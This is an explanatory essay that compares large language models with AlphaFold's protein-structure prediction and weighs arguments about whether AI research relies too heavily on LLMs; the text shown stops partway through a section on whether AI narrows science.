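# Will AI progress depend on large language models? AlphaFold and the case for other approaches

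## Language models, specialised models and what is in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, and most of the money and attention in artificial intelligence now goes to these models. Researchers also build specialised models, each for one kind of problem, such as forecasting the weather or reading medical scans. The most famous is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is not a language model. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

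People who doubt that LLMs are the future of AI often cite that prize. Whether it supports their view depends on what they mean by "LLM" and which of several claims about the future they are making. Both are easier to clarify once you know roughly how the models work.

### From predicting text to using tools

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, the model receives the phrase "so long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other words. A program picks a word according to those probabilities, say "all", adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. This time "the" gets 0.77. An LLM writes every essay or computer program by repeating these steps.

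The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are one token each, while a 12-word German title of Einstein's comes to 27 tokens. The network represents each token as an entry in a numbered list, and its arithmetic does not require the entries to stand for text.

The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017 for machine translation. For each element of the input, a transformer weights the other elements by learned "attention", so a prediction can depend heavily on a relevant word hundreds of lines back and hardly at all on the words in between. AlphaFold uses a modified form of attention.

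Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model guesses the next token of a real text, and the training program compares the guess with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make that token likelier next time. The usual penalty for a guess is

$$-\ln p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{tokens so far}).$$

If the text does continue with "all", a model that gave it a probability of 0.44 receives a penalty of about 0.82. A model that gave it 0.9 would receive about 0.11. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous number of such guesses. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an openly released model from Meta, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. To lower the penalty, a model must learn more than grammar. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum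 LessWrong, gives the example "Nine plus nine makes", which a model can only continue well if it can do the sum or has at least memorised the answer.

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, does little except continue text. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early failure in which a user asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is quite a good prediction of the next line in a list of exercises. To make models follow instructions, developers train them further on a large collection of instructions with suitable responses, and then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

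The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward rather than by copying examples. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as arithmetic, and training raises the probability of the outputs that led to a correct result. The supply of checkable problems therefore matters a great deal. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI quoted by Willison (2026), points out that software either passes its tests or fails them, whereas the quality of writing is much harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from these later training stages and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

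A finished LLM still produces its output one token at a time, but its developers have trained it to do more than predict the next word of its training text.

Language models can also use tools. Developers treat certain outputs, such as a search query, as commands. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model answering a question about which other device controls the program that the Apple Remote was designed for. The model searches for the remote and finds that the program was called Front Row. It then searches for "Front Row" and gets no match, so it tries "Front Row (software)" from a list of similar results and finds the answer, the function keys of a keyboard. The tool could also be a specialised model that predicts protein structures.

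### The narrow and the broad sense of "LLM"

In the narrow sense, an LLM is a text predictor. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey of software that adjusts itself while running, adopts this sense in a footnote, keeping "LLM" mostly for models trained on natural language and calling a model trained on data from another domain a "Transformer", even though the underlying design may be the same. Other definitions have begun to broaden. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic disciplines use LLMs, describes them as trained on text "and increasingly other modalities", such as images and sound.

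In the broad sense, a language model is any large transformer trained on streams of tokens and then, usually, with reinforcement learning. Karpathy argued for this usage in September 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that the name is "just historical" and that the models "have little to do with language", because the tokens could also be image patches, audio snippets, action choices or molecules. He preferred the name "Autoregressive Transformers", where autoregressive means that the model generates each token from the ones before it.

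A transformer that predicts the next amino acid in a protein chain is an LLM in Karpathy's sense but not in the survey's. AlphaFold is not an LLM in either sense, because it produces 3D positions for a protein's atoms rather than writing out its answer token by token. The reply that "AlphaFold is basically a transformer too" is partly right about AlphaFold's components, but those components do not make it a language model.

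The meaning of "specialised" is also unsettled. *The myth of the monolith*, a Brookings Institution essay by Kerry and Mishra (2025), uses AlphaFold as its example of "narrow AI", in contrast to general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, a later version, among general-purpose systems because it says researchers can adapt such models to many tasks, including finding where small molecules bind to a protein and designing certain peptides.

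A definition from Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, makes it clear why both descriptions are defensible. They measure the generality of a model $M$ as its average performance over a range of tasks,

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ describes which tasks come up and how often. Let $Q$ cover problems about biological molecules and AlphaFold 3 looks fairly general. Let it cover the whole run of intellectual work and the score drops to almost nothing, since AlphaFold 3 cannot draft a contract or fix a bug. Ordinary usage has the wider range in mind, and by that standard every version of AlphaFold is a specialised model.

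Defining these terms mostly resolves some familiar disputes, including whether LLMs are "just autocomplete". Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes that dispute to confusing the pretraining objective with the system people eventually use, which includes later training, tools and checks. The phrase fairly describes how a base model learns, but it is a poor guide to what a finished product can do. Lin finds traces of the same confusion in the policy of the Association for Psychological Science, which warns that LLMs can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin accepts that the warning is true as written, but objects to the underlying picture of an LLM as a bare text generator with no connection to a database or a means of verification.

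Some claims that LLMs cannot reason have a similar problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models, argues that a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer (as with the moon-landing reply), so a wrong output is weak evidence about the model's reasoning ability. Findings about base models also may not carry over to models with instruction training. Two people can both cite sound experiments and still disagree because one means the base model and the other means the product.

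The dispute over search is also partly about what counts as an LLM. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta's research laboratory who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that there is no search in "a pure LLM". He accepts that in some systems an LLM generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, but he calls these systems "no longer pure LLMs". Someone who does call them LLMs can still agree with him about how they work.

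Better definitions would not settle the whole dispute. In his remark, Karpathy assumes that almost anything can usefully be turned into tokens. LeCun disagrees about video, where he says that cutting frames into word-like pieces and predicting the next ones doesn't work very well. Experiments can provide evidence on this question because it concerns how well such systems work in practice.

### Three questions that people run together

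When someone says that progress in AI will or won't depend on LLMs, they may be answering any of these:

- Will the most useful scientific results come from LLMs?
- Will general AI, meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, be built from LLMs?
- Is research money spread too narrowly?

These questions can have different answers. If LLMs sped up programming and the reading of literature in every laboratory in the world, but never learned to plan reliably in unfamiliar physical surroundings, they might account for more useful science than any other kind of AI and still fall short of general AI. Alternatively, specialised models could deliver most of the important results over the next several years while LLMs slowly develop into general AI. That second situation would probably be temporary, because a general AI could do science itself, including building specialised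 models, so a claim that it will happen needs to specify a period.

The question about money is even more independent, because it concerns where the next dollar should go rather than which approach will eventually succeed. A funder might put the chance that LLMs lead to general AI at 90 per cent and still think the field too concentrated, if the hundredth team working on transformers adds less than the first team working on something else. Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, argues along these lines. VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* reports that he told a TED AI conference in October 2025 that anyone doing standard AI research should assume that three or four other groups are doing something very similar. In the same talk he said that current technology would bring "a lot of value in the coming years". MUFG, the Japanese banking group,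 quotes him as saying that he has not "suddenly become anti-Transformer", and he points to major advances in coding agents. Jones's view that transformers are useful is consistent with his view that the field has bet on them too heavily.

AlphaFold is most relevant to the question about scientific results, because it is a very useful result that did not come from an LLM. It is weaker evidence about general AI, since nobody proposes to build general AI by scaling up a protein predictor.

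### Four views

**Jones thinks LLMs are too narrow a bet.** His concern is mainly where money and talent go. He borrows the trade-off between "exploration" and "exploitation" from computer science, where an algorithm that keeps refining the best solution found so far can miss a much better one elsewhere. He recalls that before 2017 researchers were making small improvements to recurrent neural networks, an older design, and that the transformer made that work seem irrelevant. He worries that the same thing is happening again. The precedent shows that a dominant design can fall suddenly, but we can't infer from it whether a successor is near.

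**LLMs cannot lead to general AI.** LeCun is the best-known proponent of this view. He has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, but he expects this to require a different approach. Brown University (2026) reports that he favours systems with a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation, so that the system can plan. Developers would train these systems on video, audio and scientific data rather than on large amounts of text. LeCun now chairs the company AMI Labs, and Jones is chief technology officer of another company, Sakana AI, where he is looking for a successor to the transformer. Both therefore have a commercial interest in this view, as LLM developers have in the opposing one.

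**Most further progress will come from LLMs.** The main reasoning behind this view is in Karpathy's remark that if you can turn your problem into a stream of tokens, you can "throw an LLM at it". He was describing how widely the method applies. He did not predict that an LLM would beat a purpose-built model on each problem, a stronger claim that needs its own evidence. The large developers are acting on something close to that stronger claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that computing power will remain important.

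**Progress will come from combining LLMs with specialised models.** Kerry and Mishra describe generative AI as a "front-end layer" that people talk to, while specialised systems behind it do much of the work. They are writing about business software, so applying the idea to scientific discovery is an extrapolation. They also warn that a policy agenda centred on LLMs can crowd out investment in fields such as vision and robotics, a view close to Jones's on funding. Their view is compatible with much of what LLM enthusiasts expect. If an LLM chooses a protein to study, runs AlphaFold on it and interprets the output, people can correctly call the experiment a success either for LLMs or for combining them with specialised models.

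## How AlphaFold works and what it achieved

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a compact shape that determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle because its folded chain leaves a pocket for an iron-containing molecule that can pick up and release oxygen.

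Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape usually means growing a crystal of the protein and studying how X-rays scatter off it. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team at Google DeepMind before moving to Anthropic in 2026, said in an interview that one structure typically takes a year's work and perhaps $100,000 (Machine Learning Street Talk, *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left*, 2026). Experiments had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, while billions of sequences were known, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Even for human proteins, experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the residues, the individual amino acids in a chain, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler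 and colleagues, 2021).

AlphaFold replaces the experiment with a calculation, which gives the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

Researchers can check such predictions fairly because of CASP, a blind test that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that experimenters have not yet published, give the competing teams only the sequences, then compare the predictions with the experimental results. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, with the difficult proteins still out of reach. The first AlphaFold won in 2018. It used an image-recognition network to predict distances between residues, and a separate program then bent the chain to fit them. For the 2020 round, the team built a completely different model, AlphaFold 2, which is what people usually mean by "AlphaFold".

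### Clues from related proteins

AlphaFold 2 needs more than the one sequence. Ordinary search software first looks through databases for related proteins in other organisms. One of these databases, which the developers helped to build, covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The software then lines up the matches position by position in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Here is an invented one, with a letter for each amino acid:

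| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | M | K | L | G | E | V |
| Mouse | M | K | I | G | E | V |
| Chicken | M | E | L | G | K | V |
| Yeast | M | E | L | A | K | I |
| Bean | M | K | L | G | E | I |

Of positions 2 and 5, one always holds K and the other E, though they swap in chicken and yeast. K carries a positive charge and E a negative one, so if the two residues touch in the folded protein, their attraction helps hold it together. A mutation from K to E at position 2 would put two negative charges side by side and weaken the fold unless position 5 changed as well, so over many generations the matched pairs survive. Position 3 also varies, but nothing else changes with it, so it gives no clue about which residues touch.

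Real alignments are much messier. For example, two positions can match simply because the species are close relatives. Earlier methods dealt with this by calculating a fixed statistic for each pair of positions. Jumper and colleagues instead gave the network the alignment itself and, during training, hid some of its letters for the network to fill in. If you hide position 5 in the chicken row above, the E at position 2 is a good reason to guess K. This exercise comes from language modelling, where BERT, an earlier Google model, learned by filling in missing words.

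The software also looks for known structures of related proteins to use as templates. These usually add little unless the alignment is thin.

### The Evoformer and its triangles

The largest part of AlphaFold 2 is a stack of 48 attention blocks called the Evoformer. It works on two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has an entry for every pair of residues, so the table for a 300-residue protein has 90,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two residues relate.

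Every block passes information between the tables in both directions. To update the entry for residues 2 and 5, the block multiplies the contents of columns 2 and 5 in each row of the alignment and adds up the results over all the sequences. This carries patterns like the K–E swap into the pair table. The pair table also adjusts the attention within the alignment table, so the network can give more weight to residues that probably touch. Earlier networks transferred information from the alignment to the pairs only once. Because AlphaFold repeats the exchange over 48 blocks, a tentative estimate of the shape can change how the network processes the alignment, and information from the alignment can then correct the estimate.

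The pair table also has to make geometric sense. Suppose residues A and B are 5 Å apart and B and C are 6 Å apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart, because the direct route is never longer than the detour through B. They must also be at least 1 Å apart. No arrangement of the three residues could match a table that put A and C 20 Å apart.

Jumper and colleagues therefore arranged the updates in triangles, so that the entries for A–B and B–C help to revise the entry for A–C. Without its scaling steps, one of these updates is

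$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + W\sum_k a_{ik}\odot b_{jk}.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the entry for residues $i$ and $j$. The terms $a_{ik}$ and $b_{jk}$ come from the entries that link $i$ and $j$ to a third residue $k$, $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number, and $W$ is a set of learned weights. The sum runs over every third residue. A second kind of triangle update uses attention. Networks with only one kind still predict accurate structures, but networks with both are more accurate. Neither update enforces the 11 Å limit. The design makes the relevant information easy to combine, and the network learns from data how to use it.

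### Building the structure

The structure module is the first step that gives each residue a position in space. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle of three atoms, starts with all the triangles at the same point, and then moves and rotates them in several rounds.

The triangles don't have to stay joined while they move. In the interview, Jumper compared the older method to a robot arm with some 900 joints for a 300-residue protein, where turning one joint swings everything beyond it. Unjoined triangles can all move at once and reach a good arrangement in four or eight steps. The network learns from the training data how far apart neighbouring residues should be. At the end, a standard physics program corrects any impossible bonds, which makes the structure more chemically plausible but doesn't improve its measured accuracy.

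The structure module uses a form of attention in which each residue projects a few points into space from its own triangle. Two residues influence each other more when their points are close together. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change these distances, so the calculation gives the same shape whichever way the protein faces. Many commentators later credited this geometric symmetry for AlphaFold's success.

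The system then feeds its results back into the start of the network and runs again, which the developers call recycling. With three repeats, a protein passes through the 48 blocks four times. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the network's best guess after every block, giving 192 guesses in all. For one bacterial protein, LmrP, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces several times and needed nearly its full depth.

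### Scoring a prediction during training

To train the network, the developers needed a penalty for wrong structures. Simply comparing coordinates would be a poor choice, since a perfect prediction can face the wrong way. Their answer, frame-aligned point error (FAPE), lays the prediction over the true structure once for each residue, lining up that residue's triangle exactly, and measures how far off every atom is. Up to a constant scale, it is

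$$\text{FAPE}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{frames}}N_{\text{atoms}}}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\min\left(c,\ \left\|R_k^{-1}(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{t}_k)-\hat R_k^{-1}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i-\hat{\mathbf{t}}_k)\right\|\right).$$

$R_k$ and $\mathbf{t}_k$ are the orientation and position of triangle $k$, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the position of atom $i$, and hats mark the true values. The cap $c$ limits how much any one error can count.

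Suppose the network predicts each half of a protein perfectly but gets the angle of the hinge between them wrong. When the prediction and the true structure are aligned on any residue in one half, that half matches and the other doesn't. If the halves are equal in size, about half of the comparisons therefore give no penalty, and the cap keeps the others from dominating the total. FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a penalty on distances alone can't do, because a reflection leaves every distance the same.

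AlphaFold 2 also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the prediction reproduces the distances to nearby atoms. On 10,795 protein chains with experimental structures released after the training cut-off, the scores had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy. Biologists can therefore use them to judge which regions of a prediction to trust.

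### Training data and computing power

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. The developers then used an early version of the network to predict structures for some 356,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the real structures, which considerably improved accuracy. They made the training task harder by cropping proteins and thinning out their alignments, so the new network could not easily reproduce the old one's predictions.

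One training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Each pair of cores has a rated peak of about 123 trillion operations per second, so the run used at most $7.5\times10^{21}$ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training runs never sustain peak speed. At 40 per cent of peak, the total would be about $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP.

By a common rule of thumb, training an LLM takes six operations per weight per token. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have needed about $3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the ceiling for AlphaFold 2. The DeepMind team also trained several models and ran many experiments, so it used more compute in total, but still a tiny amount compared with a leading LLM.

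### The 2020 result

CASP14, the 2020 round, tested AlphaFold 2 on 87 protein domains (sections that fold more or less independently). Jumper and colleagues report the median backbone error after overlaying each prediction on the experimental structure and excluding the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues. The error was 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 Å for the next best method, compared with a carbon atom's width of about 1.4 Å. Across all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 Å for the next best method.

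Another common measure is the global distance test (GDT), which scores predictions from 0 to 100 by how many residues lie close to their true positions. Predictions that score above 90 are roughly as good as experimental results, and *Where to From Here?* reports that AlphaFold 2 did so for about 70 per cent of targets. CASP ranks teams by adding up their relative scores across the targets. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the second team.

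The result held outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative among the training structures. Using whole chains rather than single domains made this test harder, since a small mistake in how two domains pack together shifts many atoms.

DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Jumper gave Machine Learning Street Talk an example of how biologists use AlphaFold. One group was studying midnolin, a human protein that helps break down other proteins. The researchers ran AlphaFold on midnolin together with each of roughly 500 proteins that seemed to respond to it. In about 40 per cent of cases, the prediction showed midnolin clamping onto its partner. In the laboratory, they removed the clamped section from about ten of the partners. Nine no longer broke down as before. The tenth still broke down in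 part, and the prediction turned out to show a second clamping site. Removing that site stopped the breakdown altogether.

AlphaFold supplied one step of this discovery. People chose the protein and the candidates, and experiments confirmed the mechanism. Jumper himself describes AlphaFold as predicting the results of one kind of experiment, and he thinks the hardest part of developing drugs is that nobody understands the biology well enough to know which protein to target.

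### What made it work

Researchers can test how much a component contributes by removing it, retraining the system and measuring how much accuracy drops. This is called an ablation. AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points more than its predecessor. According to Jumper, removing the geometric symmetry from the structure module lowered the score by only about 2 to 2.5 points. Almost all the other single removals also had small effects.

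Removing one part of AlphaFold 2 at a time understates how much the parts contribute, because they overlap. When the team removed both the symmetric attention and recycling, accuracy fell by perhaps 12 to 15 points, as Jumper remembers it. He attributes this to the team having solved most of its problems in two ways, so either solution could largely make up for the loss of the other. The sequence databases show the same pattern. Jumper and colleagues found that leaving out one large collection cut accuracy by 0.4 GDT points and leaving out another cut it by 0.7, but leaving out both cut it by 6.1. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. No one idea explains the 30 points, and even the worst ablation left AlphaFold 2 well ahead of the first AlphaFold.

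How much came from the data? Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 with open training code, matched its accuracy, and then retrained it on random samples of the experimental structures. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how well a prediction reproduced local distances:

| Training chains | Share of the full set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 100% | 0.83 at its peak |
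| 10,000 | 7.6% | above 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 |

The first AlphaFold was trained on more than 100,000 protein chains and had a median score of 0.62 at CASP13. The new design roughly matched that score after training on about a hundredth as many.

This is impressive, but the 0.62 comes from a different set of test proteins, and the small-sample models trained only briefly and did not learn the rarer structural elements. The experiment also cut the number of solved structures without cutting the sequence databases. It would be badly misleading to say that AlphaFold needs only 1,000 examples, because even the model with 1,000 training chains received alignments from an enormous record of evolution.

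The variety of the training data mattered as well as the quantity. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from only a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. But models trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices, or almost entirely on proteins made of flat sheets, still scored above 0.7 on domains that contained both.

Jumper says that both versions of AlphaFold used the same training structures, which makes it hard to credit data alone for the leap from the first to the second. He calls AlphaFold 2 the opposite of the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods with more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. The human knowledge built into AlphaFold 2 was mostly about which parts of the network should exchange information. The network learned the chemistry of bonds largely from the data.

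### AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the system that also accepts small molecules, metal ions, DNA and RNA, and predicts how they fit together with a protein. AlphaFold 2 could not accept a typical drug as input.

The ablations influenced the design of AlphaFold 3. Films of intermediate structures had shown that, after the first few layers, AlphaFold 2 used most of its capacity for geometry rather than evolutionary clues. The developers so cut alignment processing to a few layers and replaced most of the Evoformer with the Pairformer, a simpler stack that works on the pair table, and accuracy improved. They also dropped the much-praised symmetric attention.

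AlphaFold 3 replaces the structure module with a diffusion module. Diffusion, which image generators also use, starts with random positions and removes the noise step by step. Jumper thinks people make too much of this change. In his account, the large network that runs beforehand probably determines most of the structure, and diffusion fills in the details.

*Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 3 places small molecules within 2 Å of the right position considerably more often than traditional docking programs do. The model also predicts protein complexes better than an earlier version of AlphaFold, notably for antibodies. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes the later addition of almost two million confident predictions of complexes to the public AlphaFold database.

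### What remains unsolved

The original structure prediction problem is close to solved for single protein domains. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that, in the 2024 round, at least one entrant predicted the correct overall fold for every target. But CASP's organisers see a plateau in harder areas, and their *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) aims to promote breakthroughs where deep learning "has yet to deliver".

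An antibody and its target don't share a long evolutionary history, because the body develops new antibodies within a lifetime. They therefore lack the matched mutations that help AlphaFold, and *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* notes that this lowers AlphaFold's accuracy. AlphaFold 2's accuracy also drops substantially for proteins with few known relatives, when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

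Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold predicts the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* discusses a test in which Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 with alternative shapes held out of the training data. It predicted 57 per cent of these shapes correctly, mainly those involving small and moderate changes, but consistently failed on proteins that switch to a very different fold. A correct final shape also does not mean that the model captures how the chain folded. When *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* tested AlphaFold 2 on folding kinetics, its accuracy was only 0.613.

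Ahdritz and colleagues hoped that AlphaFold's ability to learn from limited data would carry over to other molecules, such as RNA, for which the PDB held only 1,664 structures. So far that looks optimistic, since the CASP organisers say that in 2024 deep learning was usually no better than classical methods for RNA and DNA, and that both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

Predictions of how drugs bind to proteins also fell short of experimental accuracy in 2024, particularly where there was little similar data. A lack of data may be a large part of the problem. The Protein Data Bank has perhaps 10,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules, by one researcher's estimate, and drug companies hold many more. Inc. Russia reports an experiment in which five companies further trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 private structures. The companies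 shared only updates to the model's weights, not the structures themselves. The resulting model was highly accurate on more than half of 1,056 test structures, compared with about a third for the original OpenFold3 and about 40 per cent for Boltz-2, a rival open model. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and outsiders cannot freely test the model. If the result holds up, it shows that the right data can still improve accuracy considerably without a new model design.

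Some of the competition also now takes place in private. Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, is using this work to design drugs. According to Understanding AI, DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's weights confidential and now allows only certain non-commercial uses, which is one reason drug companies pay for OpenFold.

The first results of CASP17, the 2026 round, came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures. The news comes from the supercomputer centre itself and gives ranks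 but not prediction errors, so we can't tell from it whether anyone now predicts immune complexes well.

### AlphaFold beside an LLM

Besides attention, the two kinds of system share some training methods. Both learn in part by guessing hidden or upcoming pieces of a sequence, and both can improve by training on the output of an earlier model. Most of the differences lie in what they learn from and what they produce:

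| | AlphaFold 2 | A typical LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One protein sequence, its relatives and any templates | Almost anything that developers can turn into tokens |
| Main lesson in training | Put atoms where experiments found them | Predict the next token, then follow instructions and solve checkable problems |
| Built-in knowledge of the subject | Residue pairs, triangles, rigid pieces in 3D space | Very little |
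| Training data | About 132,000 experimental structures, plus predicted ones and a vast stock of sequences | Trillions of tokens |
| Computing power for one training run | Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | About $3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 |
| Output | A whole structure, which it refines over several passes | One token after another |
| Range | Protein structures | Most tasks that people can put into words |

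Jumper thinks that "it's a transformer" explains little about chatbots either, because they were already transformers before their enormous improvement in the last few years. The division in the table is not absolute. Biohub (2026) has released ESMFold2, which predicts structures with the help of a language model trained on 2.8 billion protein sequences.

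## The argument from AlphaFold, and whether its success can be repeated

AlphaFold 2 won two of its developers a Nobel Prize with a tiny fraction of the computing power behind a leading LLM. People who think the field has bet too heavily on LLMs often reason from this roughly as follows:

1. A small specialised system produced a landmark scientific result.
2. Money, talent and chips now flow mostly to LLMs.
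3. So the field is probably missing other results of the same kind.
4. So the focus on LLMs is too narrow.

The first two statements don't establish that the field is "probably missing" anything. Both could be true and the field would be missing nothing if protein structure were the only big problem of its kind. The argument also needs the premise that more such problems exist and that a lack of money or attention is holding them up.

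The argument also conflates two claims. The weaker one, that approaches other than LLMs can succeed, needs only a single example to prove it. The stronger one is that these approaches are underfunded, so that the next dollar would achieve more there than it would on LLMs. One success can't establish that, because we also need to know how many similar projects failed. Suppose a specialised project costs $50 million. If one project in 20 succeeds, each success costs $1 billion on average, which would be a bargain for another AlphaFold. If one in 1,000 succeeds, each costs $50 billion. AlphaFold's success doesn't show which of these rates is closer to the truth.

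The dates don't support the strong claim either. DeepMind finished AlphaFold 2 two years before ChatGPT came out, so its success can't show that the LLM boom is now depriving similar projects of resources. AlphaFold is also weak support for funding radically different designs, because it uses attention and was trained on the same family of chips as Google's LLMs. It is better evidence for applying deep learning to other kinds of data.

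### How concentrated the field is

The worry that AI research is narrowing predates today's chatbots. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI preprints and found that their diversity had stagnated. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. They were concerned about the dominance of deep learning in general, which includes AlphaFold.

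Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) suggests how such a narrowing could happen. An idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, even if a rival is better. Neural networks were at this disadvantage for decades. In one of her examples, a 2012 Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another team did the same job with two such cores and four graphics chips. Once companies design chips for the winning idea, its rivals look worse than they are, because researchers have to test them on hardware built for something else.

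LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised roughly $1 billion to develop world models. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, over 700 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the funding gap between large language models and other approaches, because it compares one start-up's funding with a year's spending on buildings and equipment by four of the largest technology companies. Their data centres also run ordinary cloud services and specialised models, and Google trains its weather models on such equipment.

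The evidence on talent is similarly mixed. Google DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team, and Jumper has left for Anthropic, which mainly develops LLMs. But in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Scientific American, August 2026), Randolph reports that some other team members moved to Isomorphic Labs and that many of the moves happened more than a year earlier. By the benchmark DeepMind had chosen, the team had largely finished its job, and outside researchers were already extending the work.

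Business use has shifted faster. Kerry and Mishra cite a McKinsey survey in which the gap between the share of companies using any AI and the share using generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. They attribute this to generative tools replacing specialised systems for tasks such as fraud detection and reading medical images. Companies buying fewer specialised products doesn't mean that scientists are abandoning specialised research, though it could eventually lead them to.

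LLMs have also changed priorities at the leading computer science conferences, where they account for a growing share of papers, though the amount of other work hasn't necessarily shrunk. In the natural sciences, LLMs are still only one method among many. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. The most common methods included image-recognition networks, support vector machines and principal component analysis, the last two of which are much older than LLMs. LLMs were already among the most common too. Because the count covers 45 years, it could easily hide a recent shift toward them.

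### Does AI narrow science?

People sometimes cite the same study as proof that the focus on LLMs is narrowing science. Hao and colleagues did find a narrowing, but of a different kind. They used a language model to turn each paper into a point $p_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. For a batch of papers with centre $c$, they measured the distance to the most remote one,

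$$\text{KE}=\max_i \lVert p_i-c\rVert .$$

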